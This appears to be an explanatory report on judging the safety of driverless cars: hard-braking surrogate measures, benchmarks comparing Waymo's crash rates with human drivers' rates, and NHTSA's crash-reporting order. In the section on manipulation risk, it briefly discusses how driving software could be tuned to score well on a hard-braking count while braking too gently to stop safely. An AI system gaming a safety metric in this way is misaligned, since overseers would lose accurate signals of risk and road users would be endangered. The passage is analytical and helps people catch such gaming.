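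Abouali and colleagues' study of Ford cars around Detroit found coefficients between 0.12 and 0.39 for harsh braking, acceleration and cornering combined. Doubling the number of events went with 9 to 31 percent more crashes, which is closer to Virginia's result. But the largest coefficient, for multilane state roads, probably reflects traffic as well as risk. Adding harsh events to the model lowered the coefficient on traffic volume from 0.87 to 0.52, so the event counts partly reflected traffic volume. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (Hossain et al., 2026) found about 1 percent more expected crashes for each additional harsh-braking event, which is hard to compare with the other results because it is per event, not per doubling.

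The Google study compares hard braking from September 2025 with crashes from the previous ten years, so its model mostly relates braking to crashes that had already happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the finding to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. To show that hard braking is a leading measure, researchers would need to collect it first and then compare it with later crashes. The Detroit study has the same weakness, since its events are from 2020 and its crashes from 2015 to 2019.

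In a comparison of one month of braking data with monthly crash counts, hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Over the full decade, the California segments averaged 13 crashes each. The 18-fold difference is a fair measure of how much faster braking data accumulate, but it does not mean that 17 out of 18 roads lack crash records.

Google's example of a successful detection is a freeway merge between US 101 and Interstate 880 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways, yet the California coefficient implies that a road with 70 times the braking rate would have only about 9 percent more crashes, other things being equal. The researchers chose the site because it had the highest crash rate, so this example does not show how many other roads with heavy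 braking have few crashes.

### Hotspots in Sydney

Mihăiţă, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia*, used data from more than 700,000 connected vehicles in New South Wales from April 2020 to December 2021. They counted braking above 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²), cornering above 0.47 g and acceleration above 0.5 g. Their braking threshold is much stricter than Google's. They removed the strongest 1 percent of events as possible sensor errors, which may also have removed some real crashes.

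Eight forecasting models then predicted the next day's number of events in each local government area. The best, a simple time-series model called ARIMA, was wrong by about 20 percent on average. Central Sydney, Parramatta and Bankstown had the most events, but the researchers did not divide the counts by distance driven, so busy areas would rank high even if people there drove carefully. The models forecast near-misses, not crashes, and pandemic lockdowns reduced traffic during the period.

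To support their measure, Mihăiţă and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of near-misses with official crash records in 400-metre squares across Sydney. The comparison found a bivariate Moran's I of 0.165. This statistic measures how much high values of one quantity occur near high values of another, and 0 means no spatial association, so the link was positive but modest. In 2,681 squares, near-misses were common but recorded crashes were few.

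The counts alone are not enough to support the researchers' conclusions that those squares have hidden risk that crash records miss and that near-misses do more than track traffic. Drivers may be braking hard but safely there, for example at busy traffic lights. Later crash records from the same squares would help to settle the question.

### From ranking roads to ranking driving systems

These road studies compare different places with broadly the same mix of human drivers, but judging an automated fleet requires comparing different drivers in the same places. Arora and Li state that their results support no conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. The 100-Car finding on individual drivers is more relevant, but that study included only human drivers.

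The ratio of crashes to near-crashes could easily differ between human drivers and driving software. Suppose both have 12 near-crashes per 100,000 miles, but people have one crash for every 12 near-crashes and the software has one for every 60. The software then crashes one-fifth as often. It could instead crash more often than people at the same near-crash rate if it handles ordinary conflicts well but fails completely in rare ones.

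The Leeds simulations contain an example of that second pattern. The learned driver model produced times to collision much closer to those in real traffic than a standard rule-based model did. But it crashed 27 times in five simulated hours at one junction, equivalent to about 47,000 crashes a year, where police had recorded fewer than three. At three of the other junctions it did not crash at all. Liu and colleagues think the cause is the scarcity of crashes in the training data. The model simulates traffic and was not built to drive real cars, so its crash rate is weak evidence about a robotaxi's, but the result shows that a driver can have realistic near-misses and a very unrealistic crash rate.

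Some studies have used automated vehicles' own recordings. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used Argoverse 2 trajectories from 28 locations on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. Their extreme value model covered near-misses with kerbs and medians as well as other vehicles. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.75 to 0.89. However, the study defines "crash occurrence risk" as the chance that time to collision falls below a chosen threshold, so a high score is evidence that the model predicts severe near-misses. The automated cars were used mainly to record the traffic around them.

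Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, compared human and automated driving more directly. They predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and measured how often the actual value was far off. Large deviations were rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. When they simulated traffic with their own heavy-tailed distribution, they got 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for automated vehicles, close to published rates. With a normal distribution, the simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles.

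The same study condensed this unpredictability into a "risk index", which averaged 0.210 for human driving and 0.209 for automated driving. These averages are nearly equal, although the simulated crash rates differed by more than a factor of two. Many of the "automated" data sets came from cars using adaptive cruise control, which may explain part of the mismatch. The lowest score, 0.127, was for a simple controller that set its acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. Such a controller is smooth and predictable, but its formula would not make it stop for a pedestrian.

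A developer can also tune a system, deliberately or not, to do well on a near-miss measure. Software that never brakes harder than 2.9 m/s² would have no hard-braking events by Google's definition, but from 15 m/s (34 mph) it would need about 39 metres to stop, rather than the 19 metres needed at 6 m/s². Uber's test SUV in Tempe, whose software suppressed emergency braking for a second, slowed only gently until the last fifth of a second before impact, so a count of hard braking would have given no earlier warning. California's rule on reporting braking events gives companies a new reason to care about such counts.

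Time to collision is harder to manipulate because it depends on both road users, but a company usually calculates it from its own software's tracks. If the software does not detect a cyclist, the log contains no near-miss with that cyclist. A roadside camera, or a second program that analyses the raw sensor data, would give a more independent count.

### After a software update

Defenders of leading measures, including Li and colleagues, reply that crash data on automated vehicles accumulate too slowly. After a software update, this is clearly true of deaths and serious injuries, but for crashes of any severity it depends on the size of the fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles and three software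 versions. That is about 5.6 crashes per million miles. If a new release raised the rate by half, about 5 million miles would be enough to detect the increase with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, assuming the old rate is known. Waymo's fleet recently drove that far in nine days. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 30 million miles, or just under two months at that pace.

Those crashes are also only a partial guide to serious harm, since the count includes minor collisions and ones that other drivers caused. But each is an actual collision, so it is more directly linked to injury than hard braking is. Leading measures are therefore no longer the only quick signal for a fleet of Waymo's size.

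Crashes are still too rare for a small company to detect changes in its crash rate quickly. A company that drives 500,000 miles a month would need about ten months to detect a 50 percent rise, if it started from the same rate as Waymo. It could detect a change in hard braking much sooner. Li and colleagues recorded about one hard-braking event every 33 miles on local roads in California. At that rate, the company could detect a 5 percent change after about 84,000 miles, or five days of driving, although it would take somewhat longer if events cluster on the same trips.

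A change in hard braking from one version to the next shows that the new version brakes differently, but not whether it is safer. Comparing the two versions on the same streets at the same hours would rule out a change of route as the cause, and engineers could then review the recordings to find out what the cars were braking for. A sudden fall in hard braking needs the same review as a rise, because a version that no longer detected some hazards would also brake less.

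## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers, and which data does the comparison use?

Waymo's driverless cars have crashed far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and the gap is widest for the most serious crashes. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, used a different method on about 50 million of those miles and found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to police.

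Each result compares two rates, and each rate is a number of crashed vehicles divided by a number of miles. The four numbers come from four places:

| | Waymo's driverless cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Reports that Waymo files under the Standing General Order | State files of police crash reports |
| Miles | Waymo's own logs | Federal and state estimates from traffic counts |

The order requires Waymo to report its crashes, but Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily, and researchers mostly have to trust that figure. If Waymo's crash rate were actually the same as the human rate, Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than threefold to make its rate look 68 percent lower.

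In January 2024, researchers including staff of Waymo, its then rival Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons fair. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations from the discussion for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). The group recommends matching the crashes and miles on both sides as closely as possible and, where a bias remains, choosing the assumption that makes the automated fleet look worse. It also recommends not assuming that a good record in minor crashes carries over to severe ones.

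Another recommendation is to present crashes per mile, not miles per crash. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes cuts the crash rate by 25 percent, while the same 250,000-mile gain from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by half.

### Building the human benchmark

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) shows how much each matching step changes the human crash rate. It starts with all police-reported crashes in three counties in 2021 and narrows them to the kind of driving that Waymo did. The last row below applies a further adjustment that Waymo researchers published in 2024.

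| Human rate per million miles | Phoenix (Maricopa County) | Los Angeles County | San Francisco County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 2.10 | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 4.09 | 2.82 | 4.16 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 4.14 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Without freeways | 4.55 | 3.71 | 5.77 |
| Injury crashes only | 1.29 | 1.65 | 3.79 |
| With unreported injury crashes added | 1.88 | 2.41 | 5.55 |
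| Reweighted to where Waymo drives | 2.24 | 3.23 | 7.66 |

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes nearly doubles the crash rate in Phoenix. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives a rate of one per 200 miles, while counting crashed vehicles gives one per 100 miles.

The number of injured people per mile falls as a fleet grows, even if its driving doesn't change. More of the fleet's crashes involve two of its own cars, so the same number of injuries is spread over more fleet miles. The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so they can't be used to count injured people.

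Restricting the data to passenger vehicles barely changes the human crash rate. Leaving out freeways raises the San Francisco rate by 34 percent, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo's comparison still covers only surface streets, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for freeways as well.

California agencies must send the state their reports of injury crashes, but some send only part of their property-damage reports or none. In San Francisco, 66 percent of the vehicles in police-reported crashes were in crashes with an injury, compared with 28 percent in both Maricopa County and the country as a whole. Missing property-damage reports probably explain much of the difference. San Francisco's rate for all police-reported crashes is therefore probably much too low, and the injury rate is a better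 basis for comparison.

Federal analysts estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Scanlon and colleagues divided the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo's data hub uses the same correction. The correction favours Waymo, but omitting it would favour human drivers. The true figure for a given city is uncertain because the correction is a national average and reporting habits vary by place. Waymo does not apply it to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

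### Reweighting by where the fleet drives

A taxi fleet goes where its customers are, which is often the busiest part of a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, adjust the human rate for this. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each cell, and average the rates in proportion to the miles that Waymo drove there:

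benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ (Waymo miles in cell)

Suppose human drivers cover 80 million miles in quiet districts with 160 crashed vehicles, and 20 million miles downtown with 120. Their rates are 2 and 6 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the city average is 2.8. If a driverless fleet drives 70 percent of its miles downtown, the human benchmark for the same mix of streets is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. A fleet rate of 4 would be 43 percent above the city average but 17 percent below that benchmark.

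Using 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment raised the human injury rate by 38 percent in San Francisco, 34 percent in Los Angeles and 19 percent in Phoenix. The adjustment does not always make Waymo look better. In Los Angeles it left the human rate of serious injuries almost unchanged and lowered the human rate of fatal crashes by 7 percent, although the fatal-crash figure could easily be due to chance.

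The effect also depends on the service area. For Waymo's earlier Chrysler minivans, which ran only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, the adjustment to police-reported crashes was 1 percent. For the Jaguars that replaced them and drove across more of the Phoenix area, it was 14 percent.

The cells are coarse because police often record locations imprecisely and the federal traffic file has no road-by-road data for many local streets. Two streets in one cell may differ greatly in risk, and the comparison does not adjust for whether a fleet drives more on one than the other.

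Waymo also drives more in the evening and at night than human drivers do. In San Francisco, it drove 40.5 percent of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers. Chen and colleagues estimated that adjusting the human crash rate to match Waymo's hours would raise it by 5 percent for injury crashes and 16 percent for airbag crashes. They used traffic data from 2016, the only year available by hour. Waymo's hub does not make this adjustment because the yearly traffic estimates are not broken down by hour, which may make its benchmarks slightly too low.

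### Waymo's results

The version of Waymo's hub online in late November 2026 covers the Phoenix area (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million).

| Vehicles in crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
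| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row compares three Waymo crashes with about 58 expected for human drivers. By the exact Poisson method, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo requests the police report whenever its own filing lists an injury as serious or fatal, and counts the crash if police rated anyone K or A. If no report arrives in time, the crash's status is "unknown". Some serious crashes could therefore be missing, but with six Waymo crashes instead of three, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

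Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. Police files omit such vehicles too, so the exclusion is fair as long as analysts apply it to both the Waymo and human-driver data. Waymo still counts crashes in which its car stopped in a traffic lane and was then hit.

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
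|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Rear-end collisions have the smallest reduction. This makes sense because the count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

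These results extend two journal papers by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo over its first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023, and 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is higher, but the earlier rate was based on about three crashes and is compatible with a true rate from 0.09 to 1.2.

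The larger paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and five colleagues, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers check the method more than the raw data, but outsiders can repeat much of this work because Waymo publishes its miles in each map cell and an identifier for each crash that researchers can match to the federal file.

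Waymo still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and cites simulations instead. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler and replaced one of the vehicles in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other vehicle. This is much weaker evidence than the road record, because Waymo ran the test itself and a simulated car meets only the conditions that its engineers include.

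### Impact speed from the car's own sensors

Many of the crashes that Waymo reports are extremely light. The company estimates each vehicle's delta-V, its change in velocity during the impact, which is one of the best predictors of injury. Its sensors record how both vehicles were moving, and a model based on the conservation of momentum calculates the effect of the collision. In the simplest case, where the vehicles move off together:

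change in speed of car 1 = closing speed × mass of car 2 / (mass of car 1 + mass of car 2)

If a 1,500-kilogram car rolls at 2 mph into a stopped 2,200-kilogram robotaxi, the robotaxi's speed changes by 0.8 mph and the car's by 1.2 mph. Waymo uses the larger of the two values. In 41 percent of its reported crashes, the larger value was below 1 mph, which usually means scratches or small dents. The 41 percent covers single-vehicle crashes and crashes between vehicles. It excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who can be severely injured even when the car's speed barely changes.

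Police files contain no estimate of the change in speed for most human drivers' crashes, and Waymo considers a comparable human figure too uncertain to publish. A higher cut-off could work for both driverless and human-driven cars. Scanlon and colleagues note in the RAVE checklist that researchers have begun to build human benchmarks from crashes with a change in speed of at least 5 mph, the level that triggers an event data recorder. Such a benchmark would not depend on whether anyone called the police, but it would miss most collisions with pedestrians.

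### A count by the Insurance Institute

Teoh and colleagues avoided correcting for unreported human crashes. They instead reduced the automated fleets' reports to those that an ordinary driver would probably have taken to the police. They started with the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024:

1. They merged duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. For example, Cruise and its owner General Motors had both filed reports on the same crashes.
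2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car. Another two had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, had the car not carried expensive sensors and a famous name. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577.
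4. They kept the "yes" and "maybe" incidents, 159 in all, or 22 percent. Waymo had 89 of them, 64 without a human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 police-recorded crashed vehicles in 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

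The judgement in step 3 matters more than chance does. The same fleet can look much better or much worse than human drivers depending on which reports count:

| Waymo's driverless incidents, 2021–2024 | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable reports | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

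The first row compares every scrape that Waymo reported with only the human crashes that were reported to police, so the comparison is unfair. Waymo would match the human rate if about 139 of its 308 incidents that the researchers rejected had been reportable. Federal reports mention police involvement in 16 percent of all rejected incidents. If that share applied to Waymo's 308, and all of those incidents were counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44 percent lower than the human rate.

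The researchers also recorded which vehicle hit the other. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40 percent lower than for cars driven by humans, although that difference could be due to chance.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3.6 crashes per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. That rate is based on only two crashes in about 0.56 million miles, and its 95 percent interval is roughly 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

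In Phoenix, the estimate of human mileage fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, which raised the human crash rate by 22 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports traffic. They found that the drop in mileage did not alter their overall conclusion, but the 76 percent reduction for Phoenix may be a little too high.

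### Why the two human benchmarks differ

IIHS and Waymo publish very different human injury rates for the same cities:

| Human injury-crash rate per million miles | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| The same rates with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes | 1.95 | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Waymo's data hub | 1.95 | 2.49 | 6.71 |

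The correction for unreported crashes is enough to account for the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. But the match is partly coincidental, because Waymo also reweights its benchmarks by location, which should have raised them to 2.24 and 3.23 using the 2021 crash rates and 2024 weights. They may be lower because the weights shrank as the fleet spread into quieter districts, or because the crash data cover different years. Before any correction, the two groups' figures agree closely. Scanlon and colleagues found 1.29 in Phoenix and 1.65 in Los Angeles, and IIHS found 1.33 and 1.73.

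San Francisco is a different case because the two groups define it differently. Teoh and colleagues used the federal "urbanized area", which includes Oakland and has roughly nine times the surface-street mileage of San Francisco County. The county is denser, and its uncorrected human injury rate was 3.79, three times the rate for the wider area. Adding unreported crashes raises the county rate to 5.55, and reweighting can plausibly account for the rest of the difference.

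Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the county during the years that IIHS studied, so the county's human rate is a better comparison than the wider area's. Waymo's police-reportable rate of 1.56 in San Francisco is 73 percent below the county's rate of 5.77, but 35 percent below the wider-area human rate that Teoh and colleagues used. The 35 percent figure therefore probably understates the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

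Each of Waymo's adjustments tends to raise the human rate, but Waymo's rate is lower even without them. Removing both the correction for unreported crashes and a reweighting of 38 percent, the largest that Chen and colleagues found for injury crashes, would lower the overall benchmark from 3.77 to about 1.86. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 64 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent.

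### Insurance claims

Insurers would want to see claims records because they use claims to set prices. Claims also avoid some problems with police reports, because people often claim for damage that they never report to police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has compared the Waymo fleet's third-party liability claims with those of human drivers. Other people make these claims for injury or damage that they blame on the insured driver.

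The first study (Di Lillo et al., 2024) covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The human benchmark drew on more than 600,000 claims over an estimated 125 billion miles, which the researchers weighted by the postal districts where Waymo drove.

A follow-up over 25.3 million miles found that driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so better equipment in newer cars explains little of the gap.

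Studies of liability claims reflect responsibility for crashes more than involvement in them. If another driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo, the crash counts in Waymo's crash rate but should not lead to a successful claim against the company.

Insurance claims data also have weaknesses. Human drivers' claims are grouped by where the policyholder lives, which may not be where the crash happened. The human benchmark includes freeway driving, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are on city streets. Claims can arrive long after a crash, so a fast-growing fleet's latest miles look safer than they should unless analysts allow for the delay. Claims files are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis as they can with police and federal crash data.

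### Contrary estimates and other objections

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has published estimates that are much less favourable to driverless cars. According to the benchmark paper by Scanlon and colleagues, she took national crash and mileage totals, left out interstates, and compared them with every automated-vehicle crash involving any injury or damage. Scanlon and colleagues object that her human rate counts crashes while the automated rate counts vehicles, and that she did not adjust for unreported human crashes or for location.

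These differences are large enough to reverse a result. US police recorded 1.95 crashes per million miles in 2021. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that passenger vehicles on surface streets were in 9.44 crashes per million miles, including unreported ones. An automated fleet with that second rate would be no worse than human drivers, but would appear to crash nearly five times as often if compared with the police-recorded rate. The factor would be a little smaller if the police-recorded rate left out interstates, as Cummings's benchmark does.

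Waymo employees wrote this critique, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They found that several other papers also confuse crash counts with vehicle counts, including Kalra and Paddock's RAND study of test mileage. The correction for minor crashes is much less certain. An estimate based on instrumented cars puts the human rate at 21 per million instead of 9.44, so comparisons that include every minor crash are unreliable, whether they favor driverless cars or human drivers. The IIHS result is a better reply to Cummings because it counts vehicles for both groups and needs no estimate of unreported crashes.

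Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Only 6 of those 31 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes in which someone was on board. If crashes with empty cars had involved injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, Waymo's injury-crash rate would have been about 0.39 per million miles instead of 0.28, or 74 percent below the human rate instead of 81 percent. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that deploy an airbag are down by as much as injury crashes.

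Empty miles also matter because they add traffic. Suppose half of a robotaxi's miles were empty. Each mile with a passenger would then require two miles of driving, and an injury-crash rate 82 percent lower per mile would be only 64 percent lower per passenger mile. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so this matters most when a robotaxi replaces someone's own car. At Waymo's current rates, total injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. Trips that would otherwise have been on foot or by train replace no driving, so any crashes on them are additional.

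Some critics object to using the average driver as the standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. Teoh and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to ask how driverless cars compare with good drivers, and that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo uses a simulated model of such a driver in its own testing.

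To match Waymo's injury record, careful drivers would have to crash 82 percent less often than average, counting crashes in which others hit them. Careful driving cannot prevent most collisions from behind. The insurance comparison with newer cars is only a partial test because it changes the vehicle more than the driver.

Professional drivers would be another useful standard for a taxi service, but Waymo points out that no public source gives their mileage and their crashes across a range of severities. Cruise commissioned a benchmark from the University of Michigan based on 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving, but that sample contains too few serious crashes to be much use for comparing severe outcomes.

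### Other fleets

According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Researchers have crash reports for the others, but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 50 possibly police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, counting those with or without a person at the wheel. These counts do not show which company was safer, because Zoox may have driven less.

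Some older evidence suggests that results for Waymo do not apply to its rivals. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies reported to California regulators. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per mile than Waymo's. The comparison covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and it included very minor contacts. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

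*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless operation with the mix for human drivers, without using mileage. It covers every company that files federal reports. If a fleet is unusually good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of its crashes.

Comparing each crash type's share of the total correctly identifies one of Waymo's strengths but wrongly suggests a serious weakness. In Waymo's own data, intersection collisions make up 8 percent of its injury crashes, compared with about 39 percent of those expected for human drivers, and this does reflect a strength. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 percent of the human total, even though Waymo has 48 percent fewer of them per mile. Their share is higher only because other types fell further. The method also doesn't measure how often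 crashes happen, so a company with the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many of each type would get the same result.

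## What must companies report to regulators?

Companies file the federal crash reports used in these comparisons under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The agency uses the reports mainly to look for defects in automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. California, where many automated-vehicle companies test, has its own reporting rules, which it rewrote in 2026.

### Which crashes the federal order covers

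NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the carmakers, suppliers of automated driving software and parts, and operators of automated fleets that NHTSA has named and served with it, so car owners do not have to report. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

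A crash falls under the order if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the system refused. What the company has to file depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
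| Someone dies | Within five days | Within five days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| An airbag deploys | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
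| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five-day deadline is counted in calendar days from when the company learns of the crash. Monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, which includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. An injury, airbag deployment or tow counts if it involves any person or vehicle in the crash, not just the automated vehicle.

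An operator may have to report a crash even if its automated vehicle touched nothing. When a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the operator must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed to it. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its published crash rates, so rates calculated from a raw count of its federal reports will not match the published ones.

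The $1,000 test mainly removes light bumps that other drivers cause. An operator files nothing if a car rolls into its waiting robotaxi and does $400 of damage, but it files a monthly report if the robotaxi rolls into the car and does the same damage, or scrapes a post. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, objects that the sensors on an automated vehicle can push the cost of a small bump above $1,000. Earlier versions of the order had no threshold, so a fleet's reported crashes could have fallen after June 2025 without any change in its driving.

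An injury does not trigger a report unless someone goes to hospital. If a driver using a Level 2 system hits a barrier, bruises a shoulder and has the car towed away, but no airbag deploys, the carmaker does not have to report the crash. The same crash in a Level 4 vehicle would require a report within five days.

The duty to report also depends on whether the company has "notice" of the crash. Information from any source counts as notice, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. A robotaxi operator can learn of nearly every collision from its own logs. Carmakers may miss some, as Ford did with BlueCruise, so differences between brands in Level 2 reports may reflect how well the cars are connected as much as how well they drive.

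A company that fails to report fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What a report contains

The order has a standard electronic form. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024), which covers the form before the latest amendment, groups the information under the vehicle, the incident, the scene, the crash, what followed it, and a narrative. The main fields in the current version include:

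- the vehicle identification number and the version of the automation
- whether the automation was engaged
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system
- the vehicle's movement before the crash
- the damage, and whether any vehicle's airbags deployed
- the highest injury severity that anyone has alleged
- the source of the company's information, and whether further data are available
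- a written narrative of the crash.

A company can claim that three of these fields contain confidential business information: the automation version, the answer on the operational design domain, and the narrative. A claim on either of the first two hides the whole answer from the public. In the narrative, the company must bracket the confidential passages. It must also send NHTSA a letter justifying each claim, and NHTSA can reject the claim. NHTSA publishes everything else except personal information, and updates the public files monthly.

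The public files contain several records for some crashes. If a company gets new information on injuries, damage or certain other fields after filing a five-day report, it must file a complete new version by the middle of the next month. Two companies may also report the same crash if they have different information about it. NHTSA uses the latest version of each company's report in its charts, but warns that some crashes may still appear twice.

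### The argument over renewal

A US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it collects information from the public. NHTSA's last approval for the order ran for three years from March 2023, so in March 2026 the agency asked for comments on a renewal. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order, and most proposed changes to the reporting requirements.

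IIHS (2026) wrote from experience, because its comparison of Waymo with human drivers relied on these reports, most of which it had to discard. It asked NHTSA to:

- require monthly mileage from each fleet, by location
- keep one up-to-date record per crash
- use the KABCO scale for injuries, as police do
- stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and explain when they may redact details such as road names
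- record the level of automation in use immediately before impact
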